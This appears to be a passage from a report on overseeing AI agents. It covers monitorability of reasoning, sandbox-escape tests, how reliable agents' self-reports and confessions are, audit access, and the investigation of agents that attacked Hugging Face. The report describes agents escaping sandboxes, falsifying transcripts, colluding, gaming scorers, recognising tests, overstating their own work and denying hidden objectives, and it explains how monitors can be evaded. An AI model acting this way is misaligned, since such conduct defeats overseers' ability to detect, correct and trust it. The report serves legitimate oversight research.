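According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not represent other tasks. But the result weakens the pencil-and-paper argument, because models can now do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Choosing to send the wrong lease probably never required written reasoning, so to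 catch simple misconduct like this, monitors have always depended on the model's habit of writing its thoughts down.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running software, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs, and an unnamed company's model, codenamed DERWENT, did so in 32%.

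The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape. Across all runs, it escaped undetected about 16% of the time. The 16% is more relevant to how often a cooperative model would cause trouble, and the 45% to how well the monitor works when the model does try. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure predicts what customers would experience. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which supports AISI's view that monitoring still works best against behaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning.

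Newer models are also better than older ones at leaving content out of their written reasoning when told to, though AISI gives no figures for how often this happens in actual use. Brodsky reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

Tests are becoming harder to interpret. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result. A firm can reduce the problem by building test sessions from real ones, with the same tools, folders and kinds of request.

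Like AISI, the developers report that their models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is markedly less monitorable than that of earlier models, and Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline for Gemini 4 Argon. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) noted at Astra's release that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. A firm that chooses the best-behaved model may therefore have less evidence about when that model misbehaves.

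The decline isn't complete. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, but that their reasoning remained transparent when they did so. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. However, AISI sees no sign that the downward trends will reverse on their own.

### Keeping reasoning text away from graders

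During training, automated graders score a model's work, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If a grader reads the reasoning and penalises the model for mentioning a forbidden shortcut, the model can raise its score by avoiding the shortcut or by still using it without mentioning it. In the second case, the reasoning no longer contains evidence of the shortcut. OpenAI therefore hides reasoning text from automated graders during training, so they score only the results.

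Not everyone thinks this should be an absolute rule. The Frontier Model Forum points out that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, may make models safer but may require training the reasoning text. It suggests that process supervision could be the right choice even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor. That depends on whether better behaviour would make up for the lost evidence, and a developer would need another reliable way of checking behaviour to find out.

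Developers also differ in whether they hide reasoning text from graders. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, thezvi says Anthropic exposed reasoning text to grading pressure "quite a lot". If OpenAI kept to its practice of hiding the text when it trained Astra, that was not enough to prevent a decline in monitorability. A model that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning will reveal less, even if no grader reads what it does write. Developers should therefore report each model's monitorability scores as well as whether graders had access to its reasoning.

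### What a clean transcript is worth

Incriminating reasoning is usually much stronger evidence of deliberate rule-breaking than innocent reasoning is against it. Suppose that 10% of the emails in the firm's review queue involve deliberate rule-breaking, and that the agent's reasoning looks incriminating for 60% of those emails and 1% of the rest. The table shows the chance that an email involves deliberate rule-breaking after a reviewer reads the agent's reasoning, and how this changes if a new model's reasoning reveals only 30% of its deliberate violations.

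| | Reasoning looks incriminating | Reasoning looks innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, reveals 60% | 87% | 4.3% |
| New model, reveals 30% | 77% | 7.3% |

Incriminating text remains useful with the new model, but there is only about half as much of it. Innocent text is much less reassuring than before, lowering the chance only from 10% to 7.3%. A model that revealed nothing would leave the chance at about 10%, however much calm and sensible reasoning it wrote.

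Both rates have to come from tests in which the reviewer knows what the agent did, and the firm must repeat them when it changes the model. The firm should also test with the same version of the text that its reviewers will read. If the provider supplies only a summary, it may omit a crucial sentence, and the rates measured on the original text no longer apply.

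## How far to trust what an agent reports about itself

A reviewer who learns nothing from an agent's reasoning text can still ask the agent what it did. The document agent could end each session with a short report on the emails it sent and any rules it broke, and the firm's staff could question it later about a particular email. How reliable the answers are depends partly on what the question is about.

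### Past actions, future behaviour and internal states

If an agent reports a past action, such as "I sent the lease to the tenant's solicitor and nobody else," an auditor can use the mail gateway's log to confirm or refute the claim within minutes.

An agent that says "I would never send a document to an address I hadn't checked" is predicting its own behaviour. No existing record can settle the prediction, but the firm can test it by giving the agent many unchecked addresses and counting how often it sends a document to one.

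An agent that reports "I didn't notice that the lease belonged to another tenant" is describing an internal state. Auditors can't check that claim against the log, and even researchers who can read all of a model's activations have no reliable way to check most claims of this kind.

Agents often report an action and their reason for it in one sentence. If an agent reports that it withheld an email because it was concerned about a client's privacy, a reviewer can confirm from the log that it withheld the email, but not why. Confirming the action shouldn't make the reviewer trust the stated reason more.

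### Why a self-report is not independent evidence

A language model has no separate, private record of its session. When someone asks what it did, the harness gives it the transcript and the question, and much of its answer can come from reading the same transcript that the reviewer has. If the harness dropped an email from the transcript, the agent will probably leave it out of its report too. In one of the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the harness reported a failed software test to the model as passed. An agent in that position could sincerely report that the test had passed.

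The report also comes from the model whose conduct is in question. If the agent sent the wrong lease because it confused two tenants, it may still be confusing them when it describes what it did. If training taught it to hide shortcuts, the same training may have taught it to deny taking them. So when an agent's report agrees with its own log, the reviewer doesn't have two independent sources.

A self-report is informative only if the agent confesses more often after breaking a rule than after keeping it. If the agent always answers "I followed the policy", the reviewer learns nothing from the answer. To interpret a confession or a denial, the reviewer has to know how often the agent confesses after breaking a rule and how often after keeping it. It also helps if the self-report includes details that someone can check elsewhere, such as the time and recipient of an email.

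### Accounts of past actions

Coding agents usually finish a task by telling the developer what they changed and tested. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 of these reports from real conversations and compared each one with the earlier messages and tool records. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. The share of individual claims that failed this check is probably much lower, because a single such claim was enough to count against a report.

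The researchers also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. About 69% of these claims overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent added code to create some missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every command it was meant to run. The user discovered this after restarting the server and getting the same errors. The document agent could make a similar mistake by reporting that it had checked every recipient against the approved list when the list had failed to load.

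Software can find many of these errors by comparing reports with records. The team gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the records that preceded it and a guide to common kinds of false claim. This detector had an average F1 of 0.93 across faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored with only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. But the human labels and the detector both relied on the agent's session records, so neither would reveal an action missing from those records.

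In cybersecurity tests described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), a language model identified the runs in which an agent had tried to cheat. Researchers then asked the agent whether it had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The agents didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted the action, they often described it as allowed. AISI suggests that they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

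This suggests that reviewers should ask about facts and apply the rules themselves. "Which addresses did you write to?" is a better question for the document agent than "Did you follow policy P-7?", because the agent can answer the first one correctly even if it has misread the policy.

A firm might instead give the agent a form with a space for unresolved problems. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Sol with 100 invented session logs. In each log, the agent had made a narrow database query and then a broader one whose results never arrived. Answering the user's final question required the broader query's results. Each log also had a matching version in which those results arrived.

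The model had to answer the user and then fill in a structured record with a section for open items. In that record, the model mentioned the missing results in 29 of the 100 logs, compared with 5 when the record had no such section. It never mentioned missing results in the twins. But in 71 logs, it declared that nothing remained open.

Rocchia repeated the test, compared the records with the answers, and found that the form added nothing. In 30 logs, both the record and the answer mentioned the gap, and in the other 70, neither did. A reviewer who treated the form as confirmation of the answer would have counted the same evidence twice. The experiment covers one model and one kind of omission, and Rocchia, who also designed the form, doesn't claim to know why the records matched the answers.

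When asked specifically whether any tool call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs in a preliminary check. All of those logs had missing data, so a model that always answered yes would have done equally well. Still, a firm should probably ask "Did every tool call return a result?" instead of leaving a blank space for the agent to report problems.

### Predictions of future behaviour

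Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine public evaluations and twelve models, counting three twice because they ran them with and without extended reasoning. Each evaluation measures a behaviour under many conditions. For example, one measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each school or university subject. The researchers asked each model to estimate its rate in each condition, then calculated the correlation between the estimated and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the estimates don't indicate where the behaviour is more common.

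| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model, asked which of two situations would bring out more of the behaviour in it | +0.22 |
| The model, asked about itself after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
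| The model, asked about AI agents in general after seeing the questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves after seeing the questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The paired comparison in the third row may work better than a direct question because it doesn't require the model to produce an incriminating number. On the pushback test, one model estimated that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, so a reviewer couldn't use its estimates to find where the risk is greatest.

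More information improves models' predictions of their own behavior, but they do about as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves. Other models' answers about themselves were a better guide to a model's behavior than its own answers. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Similar behavior across models doesn't explain these results, because on tests of agents that have to follow a company's policies, most of the variation that the researchers could measure reliably was specific to each model.

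The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. On one test of misuse under pressure, their estimates for themselves were 42 points below the measured rates.

The largest models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, although the margin of error does not rule out a small advantage. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of the behaviours in those records, but it also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

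If the document agent says it would never email an unchecked address, the firm should test that claim. If the firm can't, the measured behaviour of a similar model is likely to be a better guide than the agent's claim.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reached a similar result with a different design. Contreras gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. Contreras grouped the items into five traits and then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

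The people and the language models agreed moderately well about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between the models' self-ratings and the human ratings was only 0.09. The partial exception was wordiness, at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as much less cautious than most of the other models, but people rated it slightly above average. With 25 models, the estimates for single traits are imprecise, but the average is precise enough to rule out a close match between self-ratings and human ratings.

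The models' answers were very stable across the 30 repetitions, so repeating the question won't show a reviewer whether a self-report is accurate. Asking another language model to check the report can also mislead. For one trait, covering how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A firm that relied on the language models alone would have judged these self-reports fairly accurate.

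### False confessions and hidden objectives

A model can falsely confess to misconduct as well as falsely deny it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked three models about four traits that nobody had trained into them: inventing citations, steering users away from harming animals, giving overly positive feedback to certain users, and promoting itself. Each trait had 40 questions. Llama 3.3 70B, a widely used open model, falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of them. Two newer Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

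These rates come from small samples. Eight false confessions in 40 questions are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 35%, and zero in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The difference between Llama and the Qwen models is still large, so a firm can't assume its own model has a low rate because another model does.

The researchers also questioned a version of Llama that others had trained to have a hidden objective of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers. Eleven of the published questions concerned this objective. The true answer to each was yes, but the model answered no to eight. It said that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". It then falsely said that it had a secret objective to take over the world. A reviewer who asked only one of these questions could have concluded that the model had a hidden objective, that it had none,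 or that its objective was to take over the world.

An agent can give a wrong answer about itself without lying. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and training may change what a model does without giving it any belief about the change. This makes lie detectors hard to evaluate, because a researcher needs examples in which the model believes the opposite of what it says, and finding those examples already requires a way to detect lies.

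They partly solved this by training 13 models that mention a hidden belief in their reasoning text and deny it in their answers. One model, for example, reasoned that the user was female, used feminine word forms in a French translation, and then denied knowing the user's gender.

The researchers also built a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". Such a probe might detect a lie even when the model answers no. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared) was 0.81 on models instructed to lie and 0.65 on models trained to lie. Guessing would give 0.50. A language model that read the trained models' reasoning text reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which that text revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support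 confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful alongside other evidence.

### Can a model observe itself?

The case for asking models about their internal states depends on privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this with hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. If models have similar access, their reports could contain information that a reviewer can't get from a transcript.

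The best-known evidence for trusting an agent's self-reports comes from Binder and colleagues (2024). According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, although both had learned from the same kind of data. This suggests that the first model was using information the data didn't contain.

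A simpler explanation, from Song and colleagues, is that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, but doesn't take this as proof that they observe their own processing. A model might also work out what it would answer and then describe that answer, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls self-simulation. The paper also found that, in the tests it examined, a simple classifier given only the encoded input did as well as the model.

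Song and colleagues also tested whether models could report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence tended to report a high temperature, whatever the actual setting was. A different model could guess the temperature equally well by reading the same sentence, so the first model's report didn't require access to its own settings.

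Lindsey's experiments are harder to explain this way. He took a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to a model's internal state while the model processed an unrelated question. When he asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model named the concept in some trials. The transcript didn't contain the concept, so the model couldn't have got it from there.

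Models may therefore have some access to their own states, but it is unreliable and researchers haven't established how far it extends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a model can pass standard tests of describing another model's internal states without any access to them. A model that notices an artificially added concept may still not know why it sent an email. If the document agent says it chose an address because the tenant had used it before, the reviewer should check whether the tenant had used it and treat the agent's stated reason for choosing it as a hypothesis.

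### Training models to report honestly

Most of these results come from models not specifically trained to report their own misconduct. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced such training in 2025. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" about how it behaved. Rocchia explains that training rewards the confession for honesty independently of the main answer.

Suppose the document agent can earn one point for delivering a lease and another for an honest confession. It skips the required check of the recipient's address, but the lease arrives safely and it earns the first point. If it lost that point by admitting the skipped check, it would do better to say nothing. When the rewards are separate, it keeps the first point and earns the second by confessing. It doesn't earn the second point if it denies skipping the check and the grader can recognise the denial as false.

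The grader has to know, or be able to work out, what happened. If it can't tell that the agent skipped the check, it may reward a denial as honest. The method therefore relies on models learning a habit of honesty from cases the grader can judge and applying it to cases the grader can't. Some evidence suggests that such habits carry over. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes also admitted to hidden objectives. It also reports that confessions training achieved a low rate of missed misbehaviour. Rocchia's disappointing result isn't evidence against the method, because the model had never been trained to complete the form honestly.

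Confessions training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work. Dietz and colleagues instead put the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off. The main model writes its answer with the adapter off. The software then turns the adapter on and adds an instruction to review the answer, and the model writes a review ending in "pass" or "fail". The software removes the review before the conversation continues, so training the reporter can't change how the main model behaves.

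To train the adapter, the researchers needed reviews that included information an outside reader could not see. They gave a model the same task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one designed to encourage misconduct. A stronger model wrote the reviews knowing which instructions had produced which answer. If the stronger model had seen only the answers, the adapter could have learned to imitate an outside reader.

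They then tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to exploit invented scoring biases and to deny doing so. One was a supposed preference for answers that mention countries' populations. Half of the test answers showed such a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The biased model, without the adapter | 0% | 0% |
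| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the answers | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The biased model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 4.7% |

Because the biases were invented, the ordinary Llama could only flag some answers as odd. The adapter's reviews often named the specific bias, so they drew on something the biased model had learned. The model might have identified the bias by rereading its answer rather than recalling what led to it, but the reviews would help an auditor either way.

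The 96.6% is the best result from several versions of the method and its instructions, and the researchers trained each version only once. The adapter was poor at detecting invented statistics unless its training included them, possibly because the model doesn't register that it is inventing them. An attacker targeting the honest reporter could make it approve harmful answers after an average of four attempts, but adding one sentence to the instructions prevented this for one of the two models tested. A firm that rents its model would usually need the provider to add the adapter.

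*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a related method for finding out what training has taught a model. The researchers trained many copies of a model to have different known behaviours, then trained a single adapter to describe each copy's behaviour. The adapter is meant to also describe behaviours the researchers don't know about, but it may describe the wrong behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), 59% of this method's responses across eight tests confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have. A newer method reduced this to 29%, which would still mislead an auditor fairly often.

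### What a confession or a denial is worth

Suppose 10% of the sessions the firm investigates involve a violation, and the agent confesses after half of those sessions and 2% of the rest. These rates are invented, but the 10% is plausible. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of AISI's runs.

Of 1,000 sessions, 100 are guilty and 900 are innocent. The agent confesses after 50 of the guilty sessions and 18 of the innocent ones, so 50 of the 68 confessions are true, or about 74%. It doesn't confess after the other 50 guilty sessions or the other 882 innocent ones, so a session without a confession still has a chance of about 5% of being guilty. In general,

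P(guilty | confession) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sessions that are guilty, c is the share of guilty sessions after which the agent confesses, and f is the share of innocent sessions after which it confesses.

If the agent falsely confesses after 20% of innocent sessions, roughly the rate Cooney and colleagues found for Llama, there are 180 false confessions instead of 18. Only 50 of the 230 confessions, about 22%, are then true. The last row of the table uses the rates from the Split Personality Training test and counts a "fail" as a confession.

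| Confesses when guilty | Confesses when innocent | Chance of guilt after a confession | Chance of guilt without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 74% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |
| 96.6% | 4.7% | 70% | 0.4% |

The value of a confession depends heavily on how rarely the agent confesses falsely, while the value of silence depends more on how reliably it confesses when guilty. Silence from an honest reporter as good as the one in the last row would be quite reassuring, but only if its error rates on the firm's emails were similar to those on answers with invented biases.

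Asking about every email is less useful because violations are rare. If one email in 10,000 involves a violation, the agent in the first row will make about 200 false confessions and, on average, 0.5 true ones for every 10,000 emails. The firm would do better to question the agent about sessions it already has some reason to suspect.

A second confession adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the first. In the first row, two independent confessions would raise the chance of guilt from 10% to nearly 99%. If the agent always repeats its first answer, the chance stays at 74%, where the first confession left it.

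### Using self-reports in an audit

A self-report is a good reason to start an inquiry. If the agent reports that it sent a lease to the wrong address at 10:15, the reviewer can look for that email in the gateway's log. This takes minutes, so it is worth doing even if most confessions are false. However, a denial shouldn't end an inquiry or release an email that the monitor has held.

The reviewer's finding must be based on records the agent didn't write, ideally from a separate system such as the gateway. If the gateway has no trace of the email, the agent's confession may be false or the email may have left by another route, so the verdict is "undecidable" unless another record settles it. A second answer from the same agent can't replace that record, nor can another language model's opinion of the first answer.

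Anyone who wants to give weight to an agent's self-reports must also measure their error rates. The firm can collect sessions in which independent records show that its agent broke a rule, add a larger set in which they show that it didn't, and ask the agent the same fixed questions at the end of each. The sessions should come from the model under test, because a model may respond differently to a transcript of actions it never took. As with seeded leaks, if the agent makes no false confessions in 300 sessions where it broke no rule, its false-confession rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

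These measurements don't carry over to a new version of the model. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on the same arithmetic task, rewarding only correct solutions. Depending on the run, the model solved 34% to 49% of the problems and admitted 26% to 90% of its failures. In another set of runs, the researchers changed only how the software grouped its calculations, which altered tiny rounding errors, and the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%.

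Larger models also varied considerably in how often they admitted failure, although their success at the task varied more too. Feng and colleagues could make the small model more consistent by discouraging it from drifting from its original behaviour on problems it failed, though it then performed somewhat worse. A firm that rents its model can't do this, so it should repeat the questions with each new version, even if the agent seems to do its ordinary work as well as before.

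## Giving outside reviewers access and investigating incidents

Nearly every test of the document agent's monitor requires something only the firm can provide, such as permission to call the monitor, a copy of its log, or the agent's raw reasoning text. What a reviewer can learn therefore depends on how much access the firm grants and, after an incident, on which records it kept.

### Five levels of access

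*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, is the usual starting point for the debate about access. Black-box access only lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access covers a model's weights (the fitted numbers that determine its behaviour), its activations, and its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model or to its input would change the output. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and internal test results.

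One of its objections to black-box audits is that they prevent auditors from studying a system's parts separately. Suppose a reviewer who can query only the document agent sends it 1,000 requests designed to provoke leaks, and 10 leaks get out. The reviewer can't tell whether the agent drafted 200 leaks and the monitor missed 5% of them, or the agent drafted only 20 and the monitor missed half. The difference matters when the firm changes the agent. If a new model drafts 200 leaks, a monitor that misses 5% will let out 10, but one that misses half will let out 100.

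| Access | What the reviewer can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the agent | Whether leaks get out of the whole system | Whether the agent or the monitor prevented the others |
| Calling the monitor | Its miss rate and false alarm rate on chosen emails | Whether the firm uses this monitor on every email, and with which threshold |
| Reading thresholds and logs | Coverage, past thresholds, timeouts, overrides and how staff responded to alerts | Why the agent acted; events that no record covers |
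| Reading raw reasoning text | How much the monitor depends on this text; whether the agent mentions being tested | Reasoning that the model didn't write down |
| Working with weights and activations | Probes; emails optimised to get past the monitor; signs that the model recognises a test without mentioning it | What the firm did with the system in March |

A reviewer with one kind of access in the table doesn't necessarily have the kinds above it. For example, a reviewer with all of the agent's model weights can't tell from them whether the monitor was running in March, but a good log would show this. Thresholds and logs are probably more useful than weights for auditing a monitor, unless the monitor is a probe.

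Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, supports this view in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on its model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. It also points out that testing the final version of a model before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

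Access to the monitor's weights is more useful when someone might try to defeat the monitor. A reviewer who can only run the monitor on test emails has to try one rewording of a leak after another. With the weights, the reviewer can compute gradients and estimate which changes to an email would lower its score fastest. If the monitor catches 95% of ordinary leaks but this search finds a way to reword almost any leak so that it passes, the 5% miss rate applies only when nobody is trying to evade the monitor.

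### The case for deeper access

The main recent argument for white-box access is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the auditing institute AVERI, urges evaluators to assume that any model they test may do this.

In one experiment, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning text of o3, an OpenAI model. When they removed passages that speculated about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another test, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading the reasoning text may not be enough to tell whether a model recognises a test. Anthropic used probes and other tools on the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, about eight times the rate at which the model mentioned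 a test in writing.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive raw reasoning text, activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune the model. If a developer can suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test, evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer shows that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

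Apollo would benefit from these rules, and the o3 experiment required the ability to edit reasoning text, but not access to weights. The parity rule is still attractive because nobody has to decide in advance how much access is enough. If the firm's engineers used raw reasoning text to tune the email monitor, an outside reviewer should be able to read that text too.

### Security, trade secrets and privacy

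Developers have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Letting outsiders only call a monitor still carries some risk, because someone could keep rewording a leak until its score fell from 0.86 to 0.79. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of calls and logging them.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators and let them publish their reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators wherever they can't publish the evidence.

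For the document agent's firm, privacy is probably the hardest problem, since the monitor's log contains clients' documents. The firm could let reviewers read them on its own computers in a secure room, and check their notes for personal data before they leave. This protects the documents but slows the review. Apollo similarly expects sensitive tests to take place in isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to future research.

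A structured query interface lets reviewers get answers from the full log without seeing the documents. The reviewer writes a question as a small program, and the firm runs it on the log and returns only the totals. For example, the reviewer might ask how many emails scored above the threshold in force but were sent without a recorded release. An answer of 14 would reveal a serious problem without naming a client.

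Totals can still reveal private facts. If a reviewer learns that the monitor held 212 emails in March, and 211 when one client is excluded, the reviewer can work out that it held one email to that client. Both totals are large, so refusing to return small ones wouldn't prevent this. The interface also has to limit overlapping queries or add a little random noise to the totals. The reviewer also needs to know that the firm ran the program on the real log. One way to check is to run the program in an environment the firm can't alter, and have it recompute the log's latest hash and compare it with a checkpoint that a client holds.

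### What investigators received after the Hugging Face incident

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what outside reviewers can achieve with records that a company selects. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

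OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test they were taking contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July.

| Evidence | Who produced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
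| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged | The agents, on a server that OpenAI ran | Agents had gained control of the server by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the data |
| About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text | OpenAI's systems, from the agents' runs | Most had small gaps, and at least 96 contained false records of tool calls |
| Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI's staff | They worked for the company under review |

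The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. This selection overrepresents agents that joined the attack, so it can't show what share of agents did. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. It had selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they joined the attack.

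To check whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A reviewer would make the same comparison between the document agent's log and the mail gateway's. The comparison is weaker here because OpenAI held both records and because an agent that never used the board would appear in neither.

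Hugging Face separately reported that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

### What they could settle about conduct and motives

The records showed much of what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They divided up the work and gave one another assignments. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

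AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats communication between agents as a separate source of evidence. The messages were particularly useful in this case because the agents relied on them. When one agent sends an assignment and another carries it out, investigators have better evidence of a plan than if one agent had described it in its own reasoning.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They also believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

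This explanation fits the reasoning text, the messages and the order of events, so it is much stronger than one agent's account of itself. But the investigators couldn't test it by experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it after the incident. They couldn't, for example, tell new copies that nobody would read their transcripts and see whether the copies behaved differently.

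### What stayed open

METR couldn't rule out that agents had altered their transcripts in ways it didn't notice. All the falsified tool calls it found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to detect. It considered large-scale tampering unlikely, partly because it saw no intermediate attempts. METR also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time on 12 July, though it suspected an outside process had shut them down.

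Another weakness was the analysis. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and one missed a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart. METR didn't catch any of them lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Reviewers who use AI this way should test it with seeded cases too, for example by adding 50 transcripts with known violations and counting how many it reports.

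The agreement with OpenAI excluded important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The question about a wider pattern turned out to matter. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May.

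OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning text, while METR's private report had included more than 100. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but the influence it disclosed is a good argument for investigations that don't depend on an invitation.

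### The alerts before the attack

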